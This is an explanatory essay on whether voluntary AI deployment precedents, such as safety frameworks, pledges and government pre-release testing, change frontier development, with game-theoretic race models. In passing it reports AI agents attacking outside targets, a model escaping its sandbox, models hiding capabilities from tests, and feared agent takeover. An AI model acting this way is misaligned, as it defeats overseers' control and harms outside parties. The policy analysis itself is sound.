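# Whether deployment precedents can change the course of frontier AI development, or only set standards for later systems

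## What deployment precedents are and how an effect on development would show

A deployment precedent is a practice or rule that a developer or government adopts for releasing one AI system and that other developers, customers or lawmakers can later point to. Examples include releasing a model in stages, publishing the results of safety tests, and letting a government agency test a model before the public can use it. Companies and governments have accumulated these precedents since 2019, mostly without laws requiring them. People disagree about whether they change frontier development, which is the training and improvement of the most capable AI models, including those that are never released.

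One view is that deployment precedents can change the course of frontier AI development. If rules exist before the most capable systems do, developers who ignore them face consequences, so developers build different things or build more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues a version of this view. He says that responsible practice at one company leads its competitors to follow, because recruits, customers and journalists start to expect it.

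The other answer is that a voluntary release rule governs little beyond release. Companies train what they would have trained anyway, and at most the rule becomes the standard for later systems. Even that is uncertain. When seven companies made safety pledges to the White House in 2023, Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, could not tell whether the pledges would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

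### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer starts training a new model in January. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two parts. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images and audio through the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, its staff refine the model with worked examples and rewards, alternating this with tests until the model does what they want. By the end of spring, say, the model has most of its abilities, but nobody outside the company has used it.

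Few rules apply this early. One that does is a limit on training, where the developer postpones or stops a run, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did in the second half of 2026. Another that can is a frontier safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. All twelve covered safeguards for deployment. Nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development, but only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42.

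OpenAI's framework, which METR excerpts, uses two thresholds to distinguish between the two stages. A model reaches "High" if, for instance, it gives a novice real help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards before releasing the model and security controls while still developing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. This is the only threshold that requires safeguards against the harm itself during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

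In early summer the developer starts using the model inside the company, including to help build the next one. This stage is called internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the stage as "upstream" of release, since a company's choices about internal use help determine which later products exist and when. Outsiders see little of this stage, and the rules for it are recent and limited. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers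 report what an internal model can do, how staff use it, which safeguards surround it and who oversees it. Their proposal is partly a guide to the private reports that new rules in California, New York and the EU require. A developer may still escape some duties where the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear.

The next stage is restricted release, in which the developer gives the model to selected users before general release or instead of it. Government testing usually falls around this point. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the federal government 30 days' access before a release. The accounting firm EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) notes that an earlier draft had 90 days and that the order creates no licence or preclearance requirement. The law firm Skadden's *New AI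 Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days. Doing so would change the launch schedule after the main training is over.

The oldest precedents concern general release. In a staged release, the developer releases a smaller version first, or widens access step by step, and watches what users do with it. Developers typically publish test results with the model, in a document called a system card. They also decide whether to keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) on their own servers or let anyone download them. The 2023 pledges left that decision open. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies promised to release weights "only when intended" but did not say how red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, would affect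 the decision to release.

So most precedents apply after the developer has built the system. A release rule can still affect training, but only through the developer's expectations about release. A developer that expects to fail a test in the autumn may train differently in January. There is much less reason to do so if the developer expects to pass or values the model mainly for its own research.

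### What makes a practice a precedent

Unlike a law, a precedent does not bind a developer without its agreement, but a practice that starts as a precedent can later become law. For example, companies began voluntarily publishing frontier safety frameworks in September 2023. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted two years later, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one.

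A technical standard specifies how to do or measure something in enough detail that two laboratories could follow it and compare results. Many precedents contain nothing that specific. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, runs to one page and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The voluntary framework for testing models that the White House finalised in August 2026 may contain much more, but it was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month, so other governments could cite its existence but not copy its tests.

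A company's habit becomes a precedent once outsiders can cite it to ask another company why it doesn't do the same. The June order is already a precedent in this sense. It formalized a practice that developers had begun, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release a month earlier, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. According to EY, the order's opponents feared it would open the door to mandatory reviews, and Skadden also saw it as a possible foundation for heavier federal oversight. Precedents can also come from other industries. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) draws on the example of supervisors that regulators place inside banks to argue for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work in an AI company with access close to an employee's.

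A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and that the company can revise or drop. It may set a precedent, but a company's actions may also set one without any promise.

### What counts as a change of course

The course of frontier AI development has three parts: its pace, the capabilities developers build, and the safeguards that accompany them. A rule can change one without changing the others.

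Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out from their tests that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards and released the models. This changed the third part, but their account does not indicate that any company trained a different model. The choice of capabilities changes when a developer removes dangerous knowledge from the training data so that the model is less likely to learn it, which need not slow development. Anthropic's decision to move the start of its next pre-training run from November 2026 to January 2027 concerns pace and does not by itself indicate what the model will be able to do.

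The pace of development is hard to judge from launch dates or the timing of pre-training runs. A company may already be using a model whose launch it has postponed. Delaying a pre-training run may not slow progress either, because a growing share of improvement comes from post-training and from letting models use more computing power when they answer.

### What would have happened anyway

A precedent changed development if, without it, the developer would have trained a different model, trained it at a different time, or used different safeguards. A developer can follow a precedent faithfully without the precedent having any effect on development, if all three would have been the same anyway.

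Nobody can observe what would have happened without the precedent, so the evidence is indirect. It includes what similar companies did without signing, what a company had planned before the rule appeared, and what it gave up to comply. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead to act on its mission. If that is right, it would show a company acting on its own convictions, so evidence that precedents influence companies has to come mainly from those that followed its example.

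Even there, an apparent effect may have one of three other explanations. The most common is selection, in which companies commit to what they already do or were about to do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, but the first framework dates from September 2023, so at least that one was not a result of the pledge.

It is harder to spot when a policy and a change in development share a common cause. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The White House finalised its testing framework weeks after rogue agents had breached companies, according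 to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Someone who saw only the framework and the pause might think one caused the other, but an accident could have prompted both. The dates help a little, because the June order had set a deadline of 60 days for deciding which models it covered. That deadline expired on 1 August, so the government had work due around then with or without an accident.

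Companies' own explanations are of limited help. In September, Amodei named the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons to slow down. In November, he said that no specific incident had prompted Anthropic's own delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Both statements can be true, but together they leave it unclear how much the incident mattered.

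The remaining explanation is commercial convenience. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader may have less to fear from a general slowdown than the companies trying to catch up. But convenience is hard to separate from influence, because on Amodei's account precedents work by making good conduct commercially advantageous. The test is whether the conduct would have been advantageous without the precedent. If recruits began to demand a practice only because one company had shown it was possible, then the precedent helped spread the practice, even if every later company adopted it for profit.

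### When a standard for later systems comes too late

A precedent may matter a great deal even if it changes nothing about the models already in training when it appears. Developers will train more models, and a documented practice is easier to extend or write into law than one invented in a crisis. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

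A later standard is in time if it binds developers before the first model with the dangerous capability goes into internal use. For some risks even that is too late, since a model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. In either case, the deadline comes before release. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the European think tank CFG, similarly argues that testing before deployment does not cover important risks that arise in development, so states should intervene before potentially dangerous systems exist. Downloadable weights make the problem worse, because no later rule can recall copies people have already downloaded.

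How much time a precedent has to become binding depends on how fast AI advances. Two years passed between the first frontier safety framework and California's law. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He may well be wrong, and two years is quick if such capabilities are a decade away. But if he is roughly right, a precedent that takes two years to become binding will come too late for the systems it was meant for.

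### The main precedents, 2019 to 2026

- February to November 2019: OpenAI releases its language model GPT-2 in stages, the largest version last.
- June 2020: OpenAI offers GPT-3 through its own servers and keeps the weights.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul; four more join later.
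- During 2025: Several companies release models with added safeguards against biological misuse.
- 5 May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government testing before release.
- 2 June 2026: A US executive order sets up voluntary 30-day government access before release.
- August 2026: The White House finalises its voluntary testing framework.
- August 2026: News emerges that OpenAI has paused frontier training efforts.
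- September 2026: Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces a training delay of at least six weeks.

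## The case that early rules create pressure, and the case that they leave development alone

The argument that early rules put pressure on developers has four steps. First, rules are easier to set before companies and customers depend on a technology. Second, once one company has a working test or has let an outside evaluator in, people can reasonably ask its rivals for the same. Third, courts, customers, recruits and legislators start asking. Fourth, developers anticipate these requests and plan for them, which changes what they build. All four steps must hold for the argument to show that early rules create compliance pressure, meaning the legal, commercial or reputational harm a developer suffers for ignoring a rule or norm.

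### Setting rules while they are cheap

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, society can control a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

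*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology becomes harder to change over time. An innovation tends to benefit identifiable people immediately, while its harms are delayed and spread over everyone. By the time regulators understand the harms, many companies and users have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) applied similar reasoning to AI. He was a safety researcher at Anthropic and had helped draft the company's frontier safety framework, which it calls its responsible scaling policy (RSP). The strictest conditions in such a policy apply only to future, more powerful models. He argued that companies and governments will give up possible future gains much more readily than gains they already have, so the time to get their agreement is before those models exist.

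But early rule-makers do know too little, as a bill California nearly enacted illustrates. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses the bill, Senate Bill 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold made sense if the most dangerous models would be those trained with the most computing power. In September 2024, around the time the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers and does better the more computing power it uses while answering. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

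One reply is to choose early rules that still work if the rule-makers turn out to be wrong. Collingridge himself recommended keeping options open and favoring decisions that can be corrected later. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply rules to companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever their models look like, and use the rules to gather evidence before clearly dangerous properties appear. This preserves the premise only in a narrower form. An early rule can require disclosure or access for inspectors with little burden, but it is much less likely to specify the right capability at which to stop a training run.

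Late control can also succeed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators usually lagged behind and then caught up, as they did with car pollution after millions of dirty cars were on the road. Catching up only works if the damage is gradual and reversible, so the case for early rules is strongest for irreversible harms. The article also finds that societies managed risks well when a few competent organisations ran the dangerous facilities, and badly when the technology was diffuse and loosely defined. Frontier AI has some of both. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, but the capabilities of those firms' models are very loosely defined.

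### Working tests make a demand feasible

It is much easier to demand that a company run a particular test and act on the result than to demand that it be careful in general. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) bases its proposal on this. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development until they are. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic, where, according to his Harvard profile, he works on the design of its scaling policy.

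His example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say over 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get this advice from the model and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal its weights. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

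The ideal test would give novices the model and some basic equipment and compare them with a control group. Nobody can run it, because it would involve making weapons. Testers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or have a human expert play the part of the AI to find out where novices get stuck. In 2024 most testers used a simpler method, asking the model questions about chemistry and biology. These question tests can suggest that a model is not dangerous, but they cannot show that it is. They stop being useful as models improve and score well, and the developer must then run the more expensive tests or act on a warning that may be false. Several companies reached this point with their biological tests in 2025.

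The tests have a bigger gap. Hubinger thought careful engineering could make it possible to test reliably whether a model could do something if it tried, but wrote that nobody yet knew how to test whether it would try. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* adds that an advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Hubinger's answer was to leave an explicit hole in the policy for better science to fill before models became capable of taking over. A participant in the online dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* criticised Anthropic's policy as basically an "IOU on the most important questions". So the premise holds for a practice that already works, such as giving evaluators access, but for tests of a model's intentions it depends on research that might not arrive in time.

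### Outsiders begin to ask for the practice

Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top" when rivals come to copy a responsible practice. His main example is recruiting. Many people joined Anthropic because of a practice it was known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

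This is first-hand evidence from someone who would know, but he does not name a practice or a company, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may praise the practice to seem a good cultural fit for Anthropic, whether or not it mattered to them, and that rivals would then overestimate its importance for hiring. He still thinks the effects are usually good. A false signal creates as much pressure as a true one for as long as rivals believe it, but it stops working when one of them finds that it can hire excellent people without the practice.

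Critics can also use a published policy. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023), who was promoting such policies at the time, argued that a public policy creates a focal point for debate and for pressure to improve. His own comments on Anthropic's first policy are an example. He praised it for specifying the test results that would trigger stricter protection. He also asked for independent oversight because only the company's board had to approve changes, a request nobody could have made without a published policy.

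Courts and legislators can apply pressure as well. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and the practices of comparable companies are evidence of what was reasonable. This can also protect a careless company if the whole industry is careless. Hubinger thought governments were very good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies have committed to a standard and the rest are going ahead without it, because the solution is then obvious.

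### Developers plan for the rule

Karnofsky describes the planning as a roadmap. A company that expects a dangerous capability by a certain date can work back from it to decide when it needs the safeguards and how many people should work on them. He quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the requirements for its next level of models in time. The argument predicts this kind of change in safeguards before release. But the evidence comes from the company that wrote the policy, and the company might have hired these people anyway.

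Hubinger expected these policies to lead to more than extra hiring. In his account, companies promise to stop scaling (training ever larger models) when a model reaches certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet certain safety targets. He called the policies "pauses done right" because anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition for ending it, and can ask for the policy to include that condition. A company that misses those targets must move resources from scaling into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If this happened, precedents would affect the pace of development as well as its safeguards.

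In early 2025 a reader commented under the post that voluntary policies were unlikely to make any company pause on its own until it reached a reasonable level of safety. The reader also saw no likely path to 80 percent of companies having reasonable policies in time. Even Anthropic, about a year and a half after publishing its own policy, had not written the requirements for its fourth safety level, which was meant for much more dangerous models. Hubinger replied that government regulation had always been the second step of his plan. That is a fair defence, but it means the voluntary stage is mainly preparation. On this account, a developer plans because it expects a law, and has much less reason to plan if it stops expecting one.

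### Companies can revise their own promises

The opposing case consists of five separate objections and does not depend on all of them. The most obvious is that whoever writes a voluntary rule can rewrite it. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Campos (2023), who worked on AI standards, objected in particular to what he called the "white knight clause". This clause lets a company go ahead with a dangerous system if it believes less careful rivals would otherwise get there first. Anthropic's policy contained a weakened version. Campos pointed out that every company thinks it is one of the good ones, so any of them could use the clause.

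Karnofsky defends such clauses because without them careful developers might keep their promises while careless ones take the lead. Both he and Campos have a point. A company that cannot bind its rivals will rarely promise to fall behind them, so voluntary promises become weaker as competition increases. Karnofsky himself did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run.

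Companies can also loosen a vaguely worded promise without rewriting it. Campos complained that scaling policies did not put numbers on risk. Anthropic's policy called it "unlikely" that a model at its third safety level could survive on its own in the real world, a word that could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. By comparison, the American nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to limit the expected frequency of core damage to once in 10,000 years. Engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands language models, so a number for AI could easily be false precision. Campos answered that nuclear engineers started estimating such risks in the 1970s, when they understood them poorly, and improved with practice.

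Breaking a promise still has consequences. A company that advertised its safety practices may face claims of deceptive advertising, a listed company may face claims that it misled shareholders, and its employees will notice. A written promise also makes backsliding visible. *Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical pledge from 2020 to pause if AI systems showed what looked like deception or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done or nearly done these things, and the post concludes that companies should pause. But no company made that pledge in 2020, so nobody can accuse one of breaking it.

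### Most rules concern release

A company can follow a release rule and still train any model it wants. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any dangerous properties to arise during training, when it is hardest to tell what a model can do. CFG notes that thieves could still steal a model that a company has found dangerous and decided not to release. Meta's LLaMA model spread without the company intending it to.

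Defenders reply that scaling policies also cover training. Hubinger's design and Karnofsky's example do, but companies gave themselves more discretion in their own policies. Under the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework, if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put release or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. It could therefore meet its commitment by running more tests and continuing development. Some frameworks have no conditions for halting development, so this objection applies to many actual policies but not to the idea behind them.

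### Signatories promise what they already do

Hubinger's argument for early commitments can also be used against them. If companies sign because the commitments require no sacrifice until later, signing is weak evidence of how much they will sacrifice when the time comes. Selection is also a problem, because companies that sign may already differ from those that don't. Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other fields have tried to measure this effect.

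The reply is that circumstances change after a company signs. A promise that was easy to keep in 2023 may be hard to keep in 2026, and only then can we see whether it constrains the company. Until then, high compliance is weak evidence for either view.

### Rivals set the pace

Even a company that keeps an expensive promise may not slow the field. Karnofsky expects any given capability to become cheaper over time, which brings in more developers and makes them less likely to all follow the same practices. After OpenAI released o1, Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and most other frontier developers reproduced its approach. When a developer lets people download a model's weights, release rules elsewhere matter even less, because users can remove the model's safeguards. CFG puts the cost of removing them as low as $200.

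Non-signers do not necessarily set the pace of the frontier. A developer that copies others determines how long the leaders can wait without losing their lead, but not how fast they move while ahead. In 2024 Karnofsky thought the next generation of leading models would come from a few developers interested in if-then commitments. If so, those developers could slow down for a while without anyone overtaking them. How long they would dare to wait is a question for game theory, because it depends on what each expects the others to do.

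The leading company may also speed everyone up. Amodei acknowledges that his strategy works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and draws its rivals into both. Amodei says the strategy also works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead.

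Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how good the leading safety practices are. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, in which case some acceleration may be acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", so the world would get dangerous systems sooner, with better but still insufficient safeguards. He also accepts that a leading company influences its rivals. If he is right, precedents change the course of development, but partly for the worse.

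### A weak norm can displace a strong law

The last objection is that voluntary rules can prevent better ones. Campos expected companies to lobby for a weak version of scaling policies to become law. He thought policymakers would struggle to tell it from a strong version, because the two differed in details that nobody had quantified, and would like it because it seemed to require no trade-off between capability and safety. He doubted there would be time to correct the mistake, and asked for evidence that any industry had substantially tightened such a framework within five years. A commenter on Christiano's post called the policies a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the state to adopt the industry's own rules.

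Christiano thought voluntary policies make effective regulation more likely, because they show legislators what is already possible and make serious precautions seem normal. Where he had seen people discuss such policies, the likely alternative was less action. He added that he would have significant reservations if he thought they made regulation harder. His evidence was only an impression that people with more policy expertise broadly agreed with him. A reply under Campos's post argued that legislators would get many more chances to regulate, because interest in AI rules would grow with AI's effect on the economy. If they get only one chance, a weak first law may be the only law in force when it matters, rather than a first step.

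The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a current test of both cases. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding. The accord could replace legislation, if Congress cites it as a reason to do nothing, or lead to it, if Congress makes the accord's audits compulsory.

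A mild federal statute could also override stricter rules that states have already passed. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei says he wants any federal law to be mainly a floor that most state rules may exceed. This would reduce the danger considerably, but only if Congress writes the law that way.

### Where the two views predict different things

Both views expect companies to sign pledges, publish frameworks and mostly do what they promised while it is cheap. Both can also accept that some company practices become law. They differ on the following:

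| What to look at | If precedents create pressure | If they leave development alone |
|---|---|---|
| A promise becomes expensive | The developer delays, or pays for the safeguards | The developer revises the promise or uses an escape clause |
| Preparation | Signatories start work on safeguards earlier than similar non-signatories | Both start at about the same time |
| Rivals of a company with a new practice | They adopt it even when it costs them something | They adopt only what is cheap or already planned |
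| What changes | Training dates, training data and internal use | Launch dates, published reports and user access |
| Developers outside the pledge | They lose customers or recruits, or join | They gain ground, and signatories loosen their rules |
| Legislation | Laws start from company practice and go further | Laws copy the weakest practice, or legislators cite pledges as a reason to wait |
| Pace of the frontier | It slows compared with the earlier trend when strict rules take effect | The trend continues |

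The best test is whether developers keep a promise when it becomes expensive, because selection and convenience cannot easily explain why they would. The pace of frontier development is harder to interpret, because a successful race to the top could coincide with faster progress if Mowshowitz is right.

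## What formal models of technology races predict about voluntary pledges

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game-theoretic model lists the players, their options, and what each player gets from every combination of choices. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player would do better by changing its own choice alone. Such a model can show what must be true for AI companies to keep a pledge, though it cannot establish what they will do.

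### Two developers and a pledge

In an example with invented numbers, two developers each choose once whether to race or to pace, which means developing slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Each gets 6 if both pace and 3 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 8 and the pacer gets 0.

In this model, two developers each choose to race or pace. If its rival paces, a developer gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 6 by pacing. If its rival races, it gets 3 by racing and 0 by pacing. So both race and get 3, although both would have got 6 by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the developers first pledge to pace, but there is no penalty for breaking the pledge, the payoffs stay the same and both still race, even if both would sincerely prefer to see the pledge kept.

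Now suppose a norm against racing creates compliance pressure that costs a racer an amount c. One developer's payoffs become:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 6 | 0 |
| Developer races | 8 − c | 3 − c |

When c is above 2, a developer does best to pace if its rival paces. When c is above 3, it does best to pace whatever its rival does. Between 2 and 3, each developer wants to do what it expects the other to do, so it is stable for both to pace or for both to race. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

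In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer races even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, so reassurance doesn't change its choice. In an assurance game, a developer races only because it fears that its rival will. A precedent can then help without adding any penalty for racing, if a record of kept promises makes developers expect restraint from each other.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) state in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a developer should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected value, given the probability p it assigns to its rival cooperating. In the example, pacing is worth 6p and racing is worth 5p + 3 − c, where c is the penalty for racing, so pacing is better when p is greater than 3 − c. With a penalty of 2.4, a developer must think its rival more than 60 percent likely to pace. With a penalty of 2.9, the threshold falls to 10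 percent.

Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust between developers, a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss for a lone cooperator, a smaller gain for a lone defector, and a worse outcome when both defect. The penalty c affects the last two. They add that trust and incentives reinforce each other, because a company with good reason to cooperate is easier to trust, but that distrust can grow in the same way.

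### When the rule covers only release

Suppose a norm covering both training and release would reduce a racer's payoff by 4, enough to ensure pacing. A norm covering release alone would reduce it by only a share s of that amount, because the developer could still race internally and use the resulting model itself.

| Share of the cost that the release rule imposes | Cost to a racer | Result |
|---|---|---|
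| 0.8 | 3.2 | Pacing is best whatever the rival does |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | Both outcomes are stable, and pacing takes more than 60 percent trust |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | Racing is best whatever the rival does |

The share of a company's return that comes from public products falls as internal deployment becomes more valuable. A release rule might control the pace of development while that share is large, but fail once a model's main value is its help in building the next one, even if nobody weakens the rule.

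### More teams, and teams that know more

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

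Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, it becomes more likely to win, which matters more when enmity is high. But it might have won anyway, and its AI would then be more dangerous than necessary. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, teams choose total safety. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by making its AI riskier.

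Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everyone's. With five teams, the three figures are 60, 67 and 67 percent. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks, and a leader that sees a close second cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

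Both results have exceptions. Extra teams can lower the danger if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity and the importance of capability are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

A later model supports the result about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that a more fragmented industry puts more into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a university article (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether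 or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

Like pledges between AI companies, the treaties in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) have no third party that can enforce them. In one of his models, the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of non-signatories depend on one another. In the other, countries meet repeatedly and can punish a breach, but only with punishments they would not later agree to call off. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

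In a simplified model, each country chooses how much effort q to put into cutting pollution. The effort lowers its own payoff by q²/2 and raises every country's payoff, including its own, by q. A country acting alone chooses an effort of 1. If k countries sign a treaty and maximise their combined payoff, each chooses an effort of k. With three signatories, a country does equally well inside or outside the treaty. With four, a country gains 1.5 by leaving, because it can reduce its effort to 1 and still benefit from the others' efforts. A stable treaty therefore has at most three members, however many countries there are.

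Other versions allow larger coalitions, but often only where cooperation would achieve less. According to a text on such treaties from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture organisation, when the gains from cooperation are large, only a few countries, if any, can sustain an agreement. Frontier AI has few developers, which helps, but the possible gains from restraint are large. Testing whether real treaties follow this pattern requires statistical studies.

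Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, concluded that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, perhaps through trade restrictions. He warned that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. AI pledges have the same problems with participation and compliance, since a company can refuse to sign or can sign and then cheat.

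*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines a pledge that teams can choose whether to join, with punishment for those that join and then cheat. Pairs of teams race over many rounds, and safe development is slower and costs more. The model is evolutionary, meaning that teams tend to copy the strategies of more successful teams. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, teams develop safely of their own accord when the risk of disaster is above about 78 percent. Below about 33 percent, the teams do better as a group by taking the risk. Between those figures, safety is better for the group, but each team has a reason to skip it.

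Before racing, two teams can agree to act safely. If one breaks the agreement, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that punishes also slows itself. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to sign, act safely with other signatories, punish those that cheat, and develop unsafely against any team that refuses to sign. This reduces unsafe development, but some teams sign and cheat when punishment slows the punisher as much as the target.

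The model supports voluntary entry into a binding agreement, which differs from a promise that a company may drop. Han and colleagues see an advantage in not punishing non-signatories, because fast development is worthwhile when risks are low. However, a disaster in their model harms only the team that took the risk. When everyone shares the risk, the case for not punishing non-signatories is much weaker.

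### Pacing out of self-interest

Developers release models repeatedly, so they can respond to a broken pledge in the next round. Suppose the two developers in the illustrative example play repeatedly with no outside penalty, and each paces until the other races, then races in every later round. Breaking the pledge brings 8 once and 3 in every later round, while keeping it brings 6 in every round. The pledge holds if each round is at least 40 percent likely to lead to another. Askell and colleagues point out that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. They also warn that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a single round, in which nobody has time to retaliate.

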